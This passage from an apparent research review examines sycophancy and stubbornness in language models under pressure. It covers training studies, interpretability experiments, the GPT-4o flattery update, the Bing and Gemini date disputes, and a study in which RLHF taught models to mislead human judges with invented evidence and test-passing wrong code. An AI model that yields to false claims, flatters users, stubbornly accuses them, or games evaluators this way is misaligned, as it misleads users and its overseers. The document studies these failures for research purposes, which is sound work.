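Combining the two kinds of pairs removed nearly all the damage on EX-FEVER and kept most of the resistance to pressure. This suggests that the one-sided data had caused much of the stubbornness, although the combined set was also larger, with 1,211 pairs instead of 336. But in seven of the 16 cases, combined training still improved one rate and worsened another. On AQuA, Llama-3.1 yielded 11 points more often than before training.

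Qwen3 was the exception. It rarely yielded before training, and DPO on false corrections made it yield more often on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Ma and colleagues call it the hardest case because it already did well on both rates, but that doesn't explain why it got worse. Training it by imitation instead reduced yielding on three of the four datasets, and on two of those three it also corrected slightly more of its wrong answers. So training against sycophancy doesn't have to make a model correct fewer of its wrong answers, at least when the model has little sycophancy to remove.

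### Accepting a right answer from an unsure user

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested for the same problem with a correction that carries no evidence. They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a user's remark that gave the right answer, followed by "I am not sure". They then measured how often the model accepted it:

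| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step, no training | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Supervised training against sycophancy | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

After supervised training, the models rejected more than half of the right answers that users offered them. It is less clear how much of this the training caused, because the comparison includes no untrained model with an ordinary prompt. Beigi and colleagues argue that prompting a model to think step by step leads it to find reasons for whatever the user has suggested, so this prompting may itself make models accept more of users' answers. The training also achieved little of its main purpose, raising accuracy by only 10 to 16 points, to between 20% and 24%, on questions that contained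 a false claim by the user.

The supervised training used the synthetic-data method of Wei and colleagues, whose original data included both users who were right and users who were wrong. Beigi and colleagues say their version promotes disagreement with incorrect prompts, but they don't report the proportion of right and wrong users. If they kept the original balance, one-sided data can't explain the low acceptance rates.

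SMART, the method that Beigi and colleagues propose, rewards the steps of the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. In the first stage, the model explores many lines of reasoning for each question and tries more alternatives where it is less certain how to continue. At each new step, it branches on the smallest set of likely next words, or pieces of words, whose combined probability exceeds 90%. Each step then earns a progress reward equal to the uncertainty it removes:

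$$r_t = H(Y \mid \text{steps up to } t-1) - H(Y \mid \text{steps up to } t)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the possible answers $Y$. If a model is evenly split between 1989 and 1991 for the fall of the Berlin Wall, the entropy is 1 bit. A step that moves it to 90% for 1989 reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits and earns a reward of 0.53, before the researchers rescale the rewards. A line of reasoning that ends in the correct answer earns an additional reward. In the second stage, reinforcement learning makes the highly rewarded lines of reasoning more likely.

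Under this formula, a step that raised the model's probability for 1991 to 90% would also earn 0.53. Only the reward for the final answer distinguishes justified from misplaced confidence, so a wrong answer key or a mistaken judge could still teach the model to reason its way to a wrong answer.

On questions with known answers, SMART raised the models' accuracy from 12–18% to 50–60% when a user disputed right answers without giving a reason. This was close to their accuracy when nobody objected. It also kept acceptance of right answers at 65–80%. Beigi and colleagues define the training problem so that the user is wrong in every example, yet SMART didn't make the models stubborn. The most likely reason is that its rewards favoured working through the question again, which a model can also do when the user is right. Reinforcement learning on final answers alone encouraged this habit less.

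The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a more confident user might have persuaded them more often. Beigi and colleagues also don't make clear whether the model could see its earlier answer when it read the user's remark. If it couldn't, the test measured deference to a suggestion in the question rather than willingness to give up a stated answer.

### Sycophancy as learning from context

Training a model to resist false corrections may also make it less responsive to valid ones, because both reach the model as new text in the conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that a model which sides with a mistaken user is overusing a generally useful ability to revise its answers when given new information.

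Researchers gave multiple-choice exam questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and added a sentence that endorsed a plausible wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it was attributed to an expert or a textbook than when it was presented as the user's belief. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a reliable source each backed a different wrong answer, models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's.

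In some cases, the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would read the reply. This made little difference to how often the models agreed with the user, though they would be expected to agree less if they were seeking the user's approval. The user still had some special influence, since the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from the user's friend or another third party.

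In another test, the model had first answered half the questions wrong, and for these the added claim gave the right answer. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the claims from users and 27% of those from reliable sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Prompts that warned the models against deferring to users reduced the influence of both users and reliable sources, although the prompts mentioned only users. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for two smaller open models, for which the researchers also altered the models' internal activity.

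However, these adoption rates combine right and wrong claims. A discerning model that accepted half of the right claims from reliable sources and only 4% of the wrong ones would average 27%, the same as a fairly stubborn model that accepted 27% of each. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad judge an update by the support available at the time, so by their standard a reliable source deserves weight even when it is wrong. The averages therefore show that Opus 5 is less responsive to such sources than Sonnet 5, but not how well it separates valid corrections from false ones.

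*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a clearer loss for Llama-3-8B. The paper describes a test of activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. Steering the model away from sycophancy also made it agree less often with true statements, although this drop was smaller than the drop for sycophantic ones. The method had passed an ordinary test that measured only sycophancy.

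Resisting false corrections can do less harm when the model checks each suggestion instead of distrusting users in general. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a wrong hint and a valid hint for each of 500 school mathematics problems. Ordinary self-correction methods accepted every valid hint but also adopted about 8–11% of the wrong ones. A method that checked the model's reasoning adopted no wrong hints and accepted 88% of the valid ones. When the model rejected a valid hint, it worked through the problem again and could still reach the right answer, so these rejections mainly added computation rather than reducing accuracy.

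### Do yielding and updating use the same parts of the model?

Ma and colleagues looked for components involved in both yielding and updating. They compared the activity of neurons and attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) with and without the second message. They estimated how far each change pushed the model towards or away from the right answer, and listed the 50 neurons that most influenced yielding and the 50 that most influenced updating. On TruthfulQA the two lists shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model, whereas two random lists would share almost none.

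To check that the listed components mattered, Ma and colleagues copied the components' activity from a conversation with a second message into one without it. On PopQA, copying 5,000 components reproduced 63–85% of the second message's effect. They note that this confirms the components are involved in each behaviour separately but doesn't test whether the two behaviours share a mechanism. The lists could also overlap because both come from comparing a conversation that has a second message with one that doesn't, so a neuron that responds to any second message could appear on both.

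Ma and colleagues also measured the average direction in which each kind of message moved the model's internal activity. The similarity between these directions averaged between 0.40 and 0.84, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. These figures call for some caution. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured a similarity of 0.785 between directions for yielding and self-correction, but withdrew the result after finding values of 0.6 to 0.9 with shuffled labels. Ma and colleagues calculate their directions differently, so their result may not have the same flaw, but they don't report a comparison with shuffled labels.

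Disabling parts of a model gives stronger evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used examples of yielding to select 1,000 of the billions of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in Llama-3.1-8B, and did the same for Qwen2.5-7B. They avoided weights that seemed important for ordinary answers, and their examples included no reliable sources or right suggestions. Setting the selected weights to zero reduced how often Llama gave up its right answer when users pressed a wrong alternative, from 85% of cases to 49%. Setting random weights of similar size to zero had almost no effect.

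The models also became less responsive to reliable sources that gave them the right answer. The researchers measured how far a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported:

| Model and claim | Original | Weights removed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, right answer from a reliable source | 6.1 | 2.9 | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong answer from the user | 5.6 | 3.6 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right answer from a reliable source | 24.9 | 18.7 | 25% |
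| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answer from the user | 16.4 | 9.4 | 42% |

Llama's response to useful influence weakened more than its response to harmful influence, while the reverse was true for Qwen2.5. The models mostly scored close to the originals on general tests and could still learn new labels from examples in the prompt, so general damage probably didn't cause their weaker response to corrections.

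The weights involved in the two behaviours overlap only partly. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights using examples with reliable sources instead of users, about a third matched the original selection, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples of yielding. Training may therefore be able to reduce one behaviour without the other, although removing weights can't show what training would do.

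### Room to reconsider

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad ended every question in their behavioural tests with an instruction to answer with only the letter of the chosen option. According to Lee, tests that leave a model little room to reason can exaggerate the conflict between resisting false corrections and accepting valid ones.

Lee disputed every answer that four small open models gave to multiple-choice questions, whether it was right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" On one set of questions, Qwen3-4B could reply in at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words). It corrected 12% of its wrong answers and dropped 8% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and dropped 14%. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers the model corrects and $d$ the share of right answers it drops, the change in accuracy is

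$$(1-a)c - ad$$

Qwen3-4B was initially right about 66% of the time, so the same objection lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points with short replies and raised it by 5.7 points with long ones. Under the formula, objecting to every answer raises accuracy if the model's initial accuracy is below $c/(c+d)$, which is about 59% for short replies and 76% for long ones. Real users probably dispute wrong answers more often than right ones, so their objections would help more than these did.

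With short replies, Lee could steer Qwen3-4B so that it no longer dropped any right answers, but it then corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones, down from 13.8%. Lee also trained a simple statistical test on the model's internal activity to predict whether it would correct a wrong answer. The same test helped predict whether the model would drop a right answer when replies were short, but when they were long, it added nothing beyond the model's own confidence. Lee concludes that the trade-off comes partly from cutting the reasoning short.

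This weakens the case that the trade-off is unavoidable, but it doesn't overturn the training results. Lee didn't train any models to resist corrections, and giving Qwen3-4B extra room to reply didn't make it better at keeping right answers. A model that had learned to hold its position in every exchange might use a longer reply to defend its answer instead of checking it.

### What counts as a valid correction

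The studies also differ in what a valid correction contains. Ma and colleagues always supply evidence, Beigi and colleagues supply the right answer without a reason, and Lee supplies neither. A model that ignores good evidence is clearly stubborn, but it is less obvious that a model should accept a bare assertion, especially if most objections to its answers are false, as in the worked example.

Telling a model only that it is wrong can be nearly useless if the model has no way to find the right answer. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones, so it would have done better to keep its answers more often. Further training on preferences made the loss of accuracy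 worse.

Beigi and colleagues' test is easier for the model because the user names the right answer, which the model can compare with its own. But a low acceptance rate could still mean either that the model considered the suggestion and was unconvinced or that it never considered it. Ma and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by supplying notes, but their test omits the common case where a user who knows that the Wall fell in 1989 simply says so. A fuller test would give the same correction with no support, with a reason, and with a source, and measure whether the model accepts it more often as the support improves.

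All the training results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters and from short questions with one accepted answer. The results for frontier models come from changes to the prompt or to the way a model checks suggestions, not from training. Nobody in these studies trained a model to hold its position through a long argument about a program or a contract, where a correction may be partly right and the evidence may emerge over several messages.

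### How to separate wrong labels from one-sided data

None of these experiments deliberately introduced wrong labels. The closest work that did used general preference data. Wu swapped labels throughout HH-RLHF, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes experiments that swapped the labels on up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback before training a policy with DPO. Neither limited the swaps to correction exchanges, and a brief search of recent preprints found no study that did, though one may exist.

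Such an experiment would need to vary the labels and the mix of corrections separately. Researchers could take questions with known answers, generate a reply that holds and a reply that yields for each exchange, and train copies of one model on datasets made up as follows:

| Dataset, per 100 exchanges | False corrections | Valid corrections | Wrong labels | Labels that favour holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
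| Balanced, all labels correct | 50 | 50 | none | 50 |
| One-sided, all labels correct | 80 | 20 | none | 80 |
| Balanced, systematic errors | 50 | 50 | 30, all on valid corrections | 80 |
| Balanced, random errors | 50 | 50 | 30, half on each kind | 50 |

The one-sided dataset and the dataset with systematic errors favour holding equally often, so a policy that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones should learn the same thing from both. If it can distinguish them, it should learn from the one-sided data to yield to valid corrections, because every label on those exchanges favours yielding. In the dataset with systematic errors, 30 of the 50 labels on valid corrections favour keeping the wrong answer. If the policy starts with even odds and $k$ is 0.5, the formula from the worked example predicts that training on this dataset will lead it to keep 69% of its wrong answers.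 A difference between the two trained models would therefore measure the effect of the wrong labels rather than a general preference for holding.

Comparing the dataset with random errors to the one with systematic errors would show whether the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Both contain the same number of wrong labels, but in the first, most labels on valid corrections still favour accepting the correction. Researchers could also confine the systematic errors to one subject, such as popular misconceptions, and test whether the model rejects valid corrections on other subjects.

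The tests would have to allow full-length replies. They would also need a neutral second message, such as a request to repeat the answer, to reveal models that change their answers whenever the conversation continues. The experiment should be affordable, since Ma and colleagues used fewer than 2,000 preference pairs for each model. Imitating real judges would be harder, because they probably make mistakes on the most convincing defences of a wrong answer rather than on a random 60% of them.

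## Do today's models yield or insist because of their preference labels?

Until someone runs an experiment with deliberately wrong labels, the cause can only be inferred from how released models behave and what their developers disclose about training. Under pressure, released models often yield. For *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026, researchers asked 15 leading models about climate science and then disputed their correct answers. The researchers began with simple disagreement, then claimed expertise and fabricated evidence, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Every model gave way, and some even denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change.

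About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* presents this figure as the share of all correct answers that models abandoned, which can't be right. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that models answered about 90% of straightforward questions correctly and that repeated objections lowered their accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points. Losing eight in ten correct answers would have lowered it by 72 points. If the 90% and the reported drop describe the same questions, the models lost 34–39% of their correct answers in total, and roughly 28–31% at the first objection.

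The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2023 changed between 32% and 86% of their answers after one mild objection. The newer models may be somewhat firmer, but the results are hard to compare because the questions were different and the older figures also include changes to wrong answers.

The UNESCO researchers challenged only right answers, so their result can't show whether the same models would accept a valid correction. Another of their tests suggests that the models would have trouble recognising one. Even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. A model that misreads about a quarter of the evidence will sometimes reject a valid correction or accept a false one, even if it has no bias towards the user or itself.

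SycEval, a 2025 test by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, disputes a model's answers to mathematics and medicine questions, whether they are right or wrong. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changed their answers to match the user in 58% of cases, according to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About "AI Sycophancy"*. Fanous and colleagues call all of these changes sycophantic, even when a right answer replaced a wrong one. Telling the model that it was wrong, without further argument, produced the most changes for the better, while objections with citations produced the most changes for the worse. These models are now old, but the result shows why a single score can mislead, since a developer could lower that 58% by training a model to reject valid corrections.

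UNESCO's lead author, Leona Verdadero, calls the behaviour a design flaw and says that models "are incentivised to agree with their user". That may be true, but the researchers compared the answers of finished models, so they can't tell what the incentive was or when it took effect.

### Overconfident and oversensitive at once

The same model can look stubborn in one test and sycophantic in another. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, showed this mainly with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They asked it 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers, and recorded its confidence in the one it chose. A second message gave it advice from an invented adviser, described as another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers made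 the adviser agree, disagree or give no answer, and either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx".

Averaged over all three kinds of advice, Gemma switched to the other option in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, those rates were 85% and 39%. Gemma never switched when its answer was visible and the adviser agreed or gave no answer.

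To judge whether Gemma changed its mind too easily, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the model is right with probability $c$ and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, the probability that the first answer is right becomes

$$\frac{c\,(1-a)}{c\,(1-a) + (1-c)\,a}$$

A model that is 80% confident and meets a disagreeing adviser with 70% accuracy should lower its confidence to 63% and keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence:

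| Stated accuracy of the adviser | An ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually changed an answer it held with 70% confidence when an adviser who was right half the time disagreed, even though such an adviser is no better than chance on a question with two options. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreement moved it by about the right amount.

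Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect, raising Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points even when the adviser gave no answer and the model had learned nothing new. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people. A separate test with very easy questions showed that Gemma wasn't just copying the visible answer. When the researchers replaced its right answer with a wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its own answer in place.

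In an ordinary conversation the model can see its earlier answer, so both biases act together. We can apply the average figures to the model with 80% confidence. When its answer is hidden, it overreacts by a factor of 2.6, so its confidence falls to 37% and it switches. When its answer is visible, Kumaran and colleagues estimate that it still overreacts by a factor of 2, but seeing the answer boosts its confidence, which ends up at 67%, close to the ideal 63%. A developer who measured only the final confidence might wrongly conclude that the model weighs criticism sensibly, because the two large errors nearly cancel.

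If the developer then rewarded the model for holding its position, the training could make it less sensitive to criticism or more strongly influenced by its own first answer. Either change would make the model yield less often. The second would also make it harder to correct, because the model sees its first answer whether that answer is right or wrong.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, also stuck to their answers more when they could see them. GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement, but the researchers couldn't test this in o1-preview because they had no access to its probabilities. The disagreement came from another model, so a wish to please the user can't fully explain the overreaction. But advisers in real conversations rarely state their accuracy, and the accuracy stated in the experiment was made up. Gemma got about three-quarters of the questions right,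 so a disagreeing adviser was right only about a quarter of the time, whatever the message claimed. The experiment therefore measures whether Gemma correctly used what it was told, rather than whether switching improved its answers. It also doesn't show which part of training produced the two biases.

### Which stage of training is responsible?

Developers of some open models publish a copy from each stage of training, so researchers can see when yielding appears. Training usually begins by producing a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example replies, and training on preference labels comes last. If preference labels cause models to yield, yielding should increase at that last stage.

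A count of changed answers combines how far a user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues first had to separate the two in their comparison of 13 such copies, discussed earlier. They measure firmness as the log-odds of the model's answer against the one the user suggests. If a model gives the right answer 90% probability and the suggested one 5%, the log-odds are log(90/5), or 2.9. At 50% and 30%, they are only 0.5. A claim that lowers the log-odds by 2 overturns the second answer but not the first, although it moved both models equally.

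Training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, while accuracy rose by only a few points on most of the question sets. The finished models therefore abandoned fewer answers when a claim appeared in the question itself, even though they gave the claim no less weight. Yao and colleagues note that a larger lead protects wrong answers from correction as well as right answers from bad suggestions. General overconfidence can therefore make a model more insistent even if every label on a correction exchange is right.

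In conversation, though, the finished models yielded more than the base models. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their right answers, even loosely held ones. The finished models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and 6% to 52% of their most firmly held ones. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, models with any later training switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases. Several of them switched about as often from firmly held answers as from loosely held ones.

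Supervised fine-tuning had already made the models yield before any preference training. Preference training then affected models differently. Models in the Tülu 3 family yielded most after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced yielding. In OLMo 2, yielding increased at every stage.

A second comparison, by Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three families of open models and three tests. One was SycEval, restricted to answers that the model had got right. GPT-5.5 wrote objections at four levels, from simple disagreement to false arguments with citations, and GPT-5.4 mini judged the replies. The researchers measured how often each model gave up a right answer:

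| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The other two tests measured agreement with the user's opinions and excessive validation in personal advice. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role and that sycophancy is mostly in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

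Both studies find that preference training reduces yielding in conversation in Tülu 3 and increases it in an OLMo model, although they tested different generations of OLMo. This agreement is more informative than either study's average, because the researchers used different questions, objections and ways of scoring.

The two studies conflict on the base models, which yield least in the first study and most in the second. The conflict is especially clear for Tülu 3, because both studies start from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The difference in objections probably explains much of the conflict. When Yao and colleagues only asked this base model whether it was sure, it gave up no more than about a fifth of its right answers at any level of firmness. When they named a wrong alternative, it gave up about half, much closer to the 59% that Yang and colleagues found with more elaborate objections.

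Some of the remaining difference between the two studies may come from how the models answered. Yao and colleagues measured the probability of each letter in a multiple-choice question, while Yang and colleagues had the models write freely. A base model has not been trained to hold a conversation, so when it writes freely, its answer may change from right to wrong simply because it continues the text badly. Yang and colleagues removed incoherent replies, but a coherent reply can still change the answer by accident.

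The two studies therefore attribute sycophancy to different training stages. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to claims in the question comes from the base model, and that yielding in conversation comes from later training, starting with supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues attribute sycophancy to the base stage and supervised fine-tuning together, but their figures support this better for some kinds of sycophancy than for others. Excessive validation rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, from 41–53% to 75–84%. Yielding to objections fell at the same stage in all three models, so on this test supervised fine-tuning seems to reduce sycophancy.

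Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The four datasets with the highest scores were all for supervised fine-tuning. Preference data scored about as high on average in two of the three model families, but there was much less of it. The researchers caution that these scores don't establish cause. The average is a poor guide to the effect of preference data because DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and the rejected reply. If both replies flatter the user equally, the pair scores high but doesn't train the model for or against flattery.

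Even if a comparison of training stages traced a model's yielding or insisting to supervised fine-tuning, preference labels could still be partly responsible. Developers often take the example replies for that stage from another assistant, which may itself have learned from preferences. The new model would then imitate habits that the other assistant's preference labels had helped to produce.

Comparing training stages shows that a model can learn to yield before it is trained on any preference labels of its own. It can't show a general effect of preference labels, because the effect depends on the labels. Under the formal account of Shapira and colleagues, training increases agreement only where agreeing replies earn higher scores, which fits the finding that one model family's labels reduced yielding while another's increased it. Both studies also use small models, with at most 8 billion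 parameters in their main comparisons. Only the large companies can repeat the comparison on the assistants that most people use, because they don't publish copies from each stage.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of feedback changing a deployed model comes from OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users noticed that ChatGPT had become very flattering.

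OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals at once and that their relative weights shape the result. The update included a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI blames their combined effect for weakening the main signal.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a minor signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the policy starts with even odds and $k$ is 0.5, it flatters 12% of the time when trained on the main signal alone. Adding the ratings with a weight of 0.2 cuts the honest reply's lead to 0.4 points, and flattery rises to 31%. With a weight of 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, and the policy flatters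 60% of the time.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided whether a model could launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the favourable results. The trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded.

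This is better evidence about cause than any test of a finished model, because the change happened quickly and OpenAI knows how it trained the model. Still, OpenAI changed several things together and hasn't published results for the ratings alone, so we don't know how much they contributed. The ratings also weren't preference labels in the usual sense. A thumbs-up may accurately record that a user liked one reply, and it becomes an error only when the developer treats it as a sign that the reply was good.

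The OpenAI case is also compatible with the findings on open models. Yang and colleagues found that preference training usually had a small effect under the three recipes they tested. OpenAI changed the recipe for a model whose behaviour was already established, and the public noticed the difference within days. Whichever stage first makes a model sycophantic, a later reward can make it more so. The feedback in this case pushed the model towards agreement, so it is not an example of feedback making a deployed model stubborn.

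### Two arguments about the date

People who believe that training makes models stubborn can point to two well-known conversations. The first took place in February 2023, shortly after Microsoft added a chat assistant to its search engine, Bing. A user asked where he could see *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened in December 2022. Bing replied that the film wasn't out yet. It gave the current date as 12 February 2023 but then insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that something was wrong with the user's phone, and told him he had not been a good user.

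The assistant was plainly stubborn, but nothing in the conversation suggests that a preference label was the cause. It had the right date and contradicted it, so the argument began with a failure of reasoning. After that, it wrote each reply with more of its own earlier claims in view. Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing even one earlier answer makes a model more confident in it. Microsoft explained Bing's odd behaviour in those weeks by saying that long conversations could confuse the model and that it sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Each of these could produce the same argument even if the preference labels were perfect or there were none.

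The writer Gwern Branwen suggested at the time that Bing's model was probably a version of GPT-4 that had learned from examples of dialogue but had not gone through RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was GPT-4, but Branwen had inferred the lack of RLHF from how the assistant behaved, so it would be circular to use that lack to explain the behaviour. If he was right, faulty preference labels can't have caused Bing's stubbornness, and a model can insist without them. If he was wrong, labels may have played some part, but we can't tell from the conversation which labels or whether they were faulty.

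In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a similar argument with Google's Gemini 3, which he tried shortly before its release. The model insisted that the year was not 2025. When he showed it news articles and images, it accused him of trying to trick it and pointed to supposed signs that they were fake. Karpathy then realised that he had not switched on its search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the date, conceded that he had been right and apologised.

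Gemini 3's training data contained little or nothing from 2025, and without search it couldn't independently check the date. All of Karpathy's evidence could have been fabricated. In the UNESCO test, where researchers supported false claims with fabricated evidence, rejecting evidence in the same way would have helped a model keep its right answers. Gemini 3 was too confident, but it changed its answer as soon as it had a source that the user didn't control. A model that had learned to hold its position in every exchange would have been more likely to dismiss the search results.

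Faulty labels could still have contributed. A model judge with training data as old as the model's might have preferred replies that insisted the year was 2024. But a model that didn't know the date could produce the same conversation without ever having seen a faulty label, so the conversation doesn't show whether faulty labels played a part. To find out, Google would have to put the same dispute to copies of the model from before and after preference training, with search switched off, and count how often each one yields. It could then check whether the labels on disputes about dates had favoured the wrong replies.

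Both conversations also became famous because they were funny. People have no reason to post a screenshot of a model accepting a user's correction about the date, so even a large collection of conversations like these two would provide little evidence of how often models insist.

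## Can wrong labels change more than the behaviour they were attached to?

If a judge wrongly rewards a model for insisting that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991, the model might learn only the false date. But it might also learn to defend its answers about recent history whenever users dispute them, or to defend anything it has already said on any subject. Defending everything would be a disposition, meaning a tendency that appears across many situations, including ones the training data never covered, so a few wrong labels could do disproportionate damage.

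In some experiments, errors in the training data affected the model's behaviour well beyond the examples that contained them, while in others the effects were limited to those examples. None measured how the trained model responds to a valid correction, so applying the results to stubbornness is an inference.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged whether the results were correct, with 3 minutes for an answer and 10 for a program, and earned more when they were right. The table compares their judgements of the models before and after RLHF:

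| Task and source of the reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong results that judges approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall, judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the results after training, although accuracy hardly improved. The judges still put in effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests for them than before.

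Training changed how the models argued for wrong answers. Before training, a model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which made the mistake easier to spot. Afterwards it argued consistently and supported its choice with selective quotations or more convincing invented evidence. One judge accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had invented. The models' programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the judges wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

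These results suggest that training can raise the judges' error rate, which the worked example treated as fixed. After training, judges approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers to questions. If a developer had used those verdicts for another round of training, most of the wrong answers would have been labelled correct.

Much of this effect may come from faults in the setup, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. The model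 being trained could therefore learn to argue better but not to find the correct answer. When the critics reran the original setup, it chose the same option about 98% of the time.

The critics then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again left out part of the passage, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended on more than the missing text.

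The critics reran only the version with general preferences and didn't repeat the human study. For the programming task, they point out that training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. The length limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check, but the critics didn't test this.

According to the ICLR Blogposts critique, Wen and colleagues consider the missing information part of their design. They withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either. They also argue that common training software cuts texts off, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still face the problem. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. However, their paper mentions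 neither limit, and a judge who has three minutes with a passage has more information than one who never sees it.

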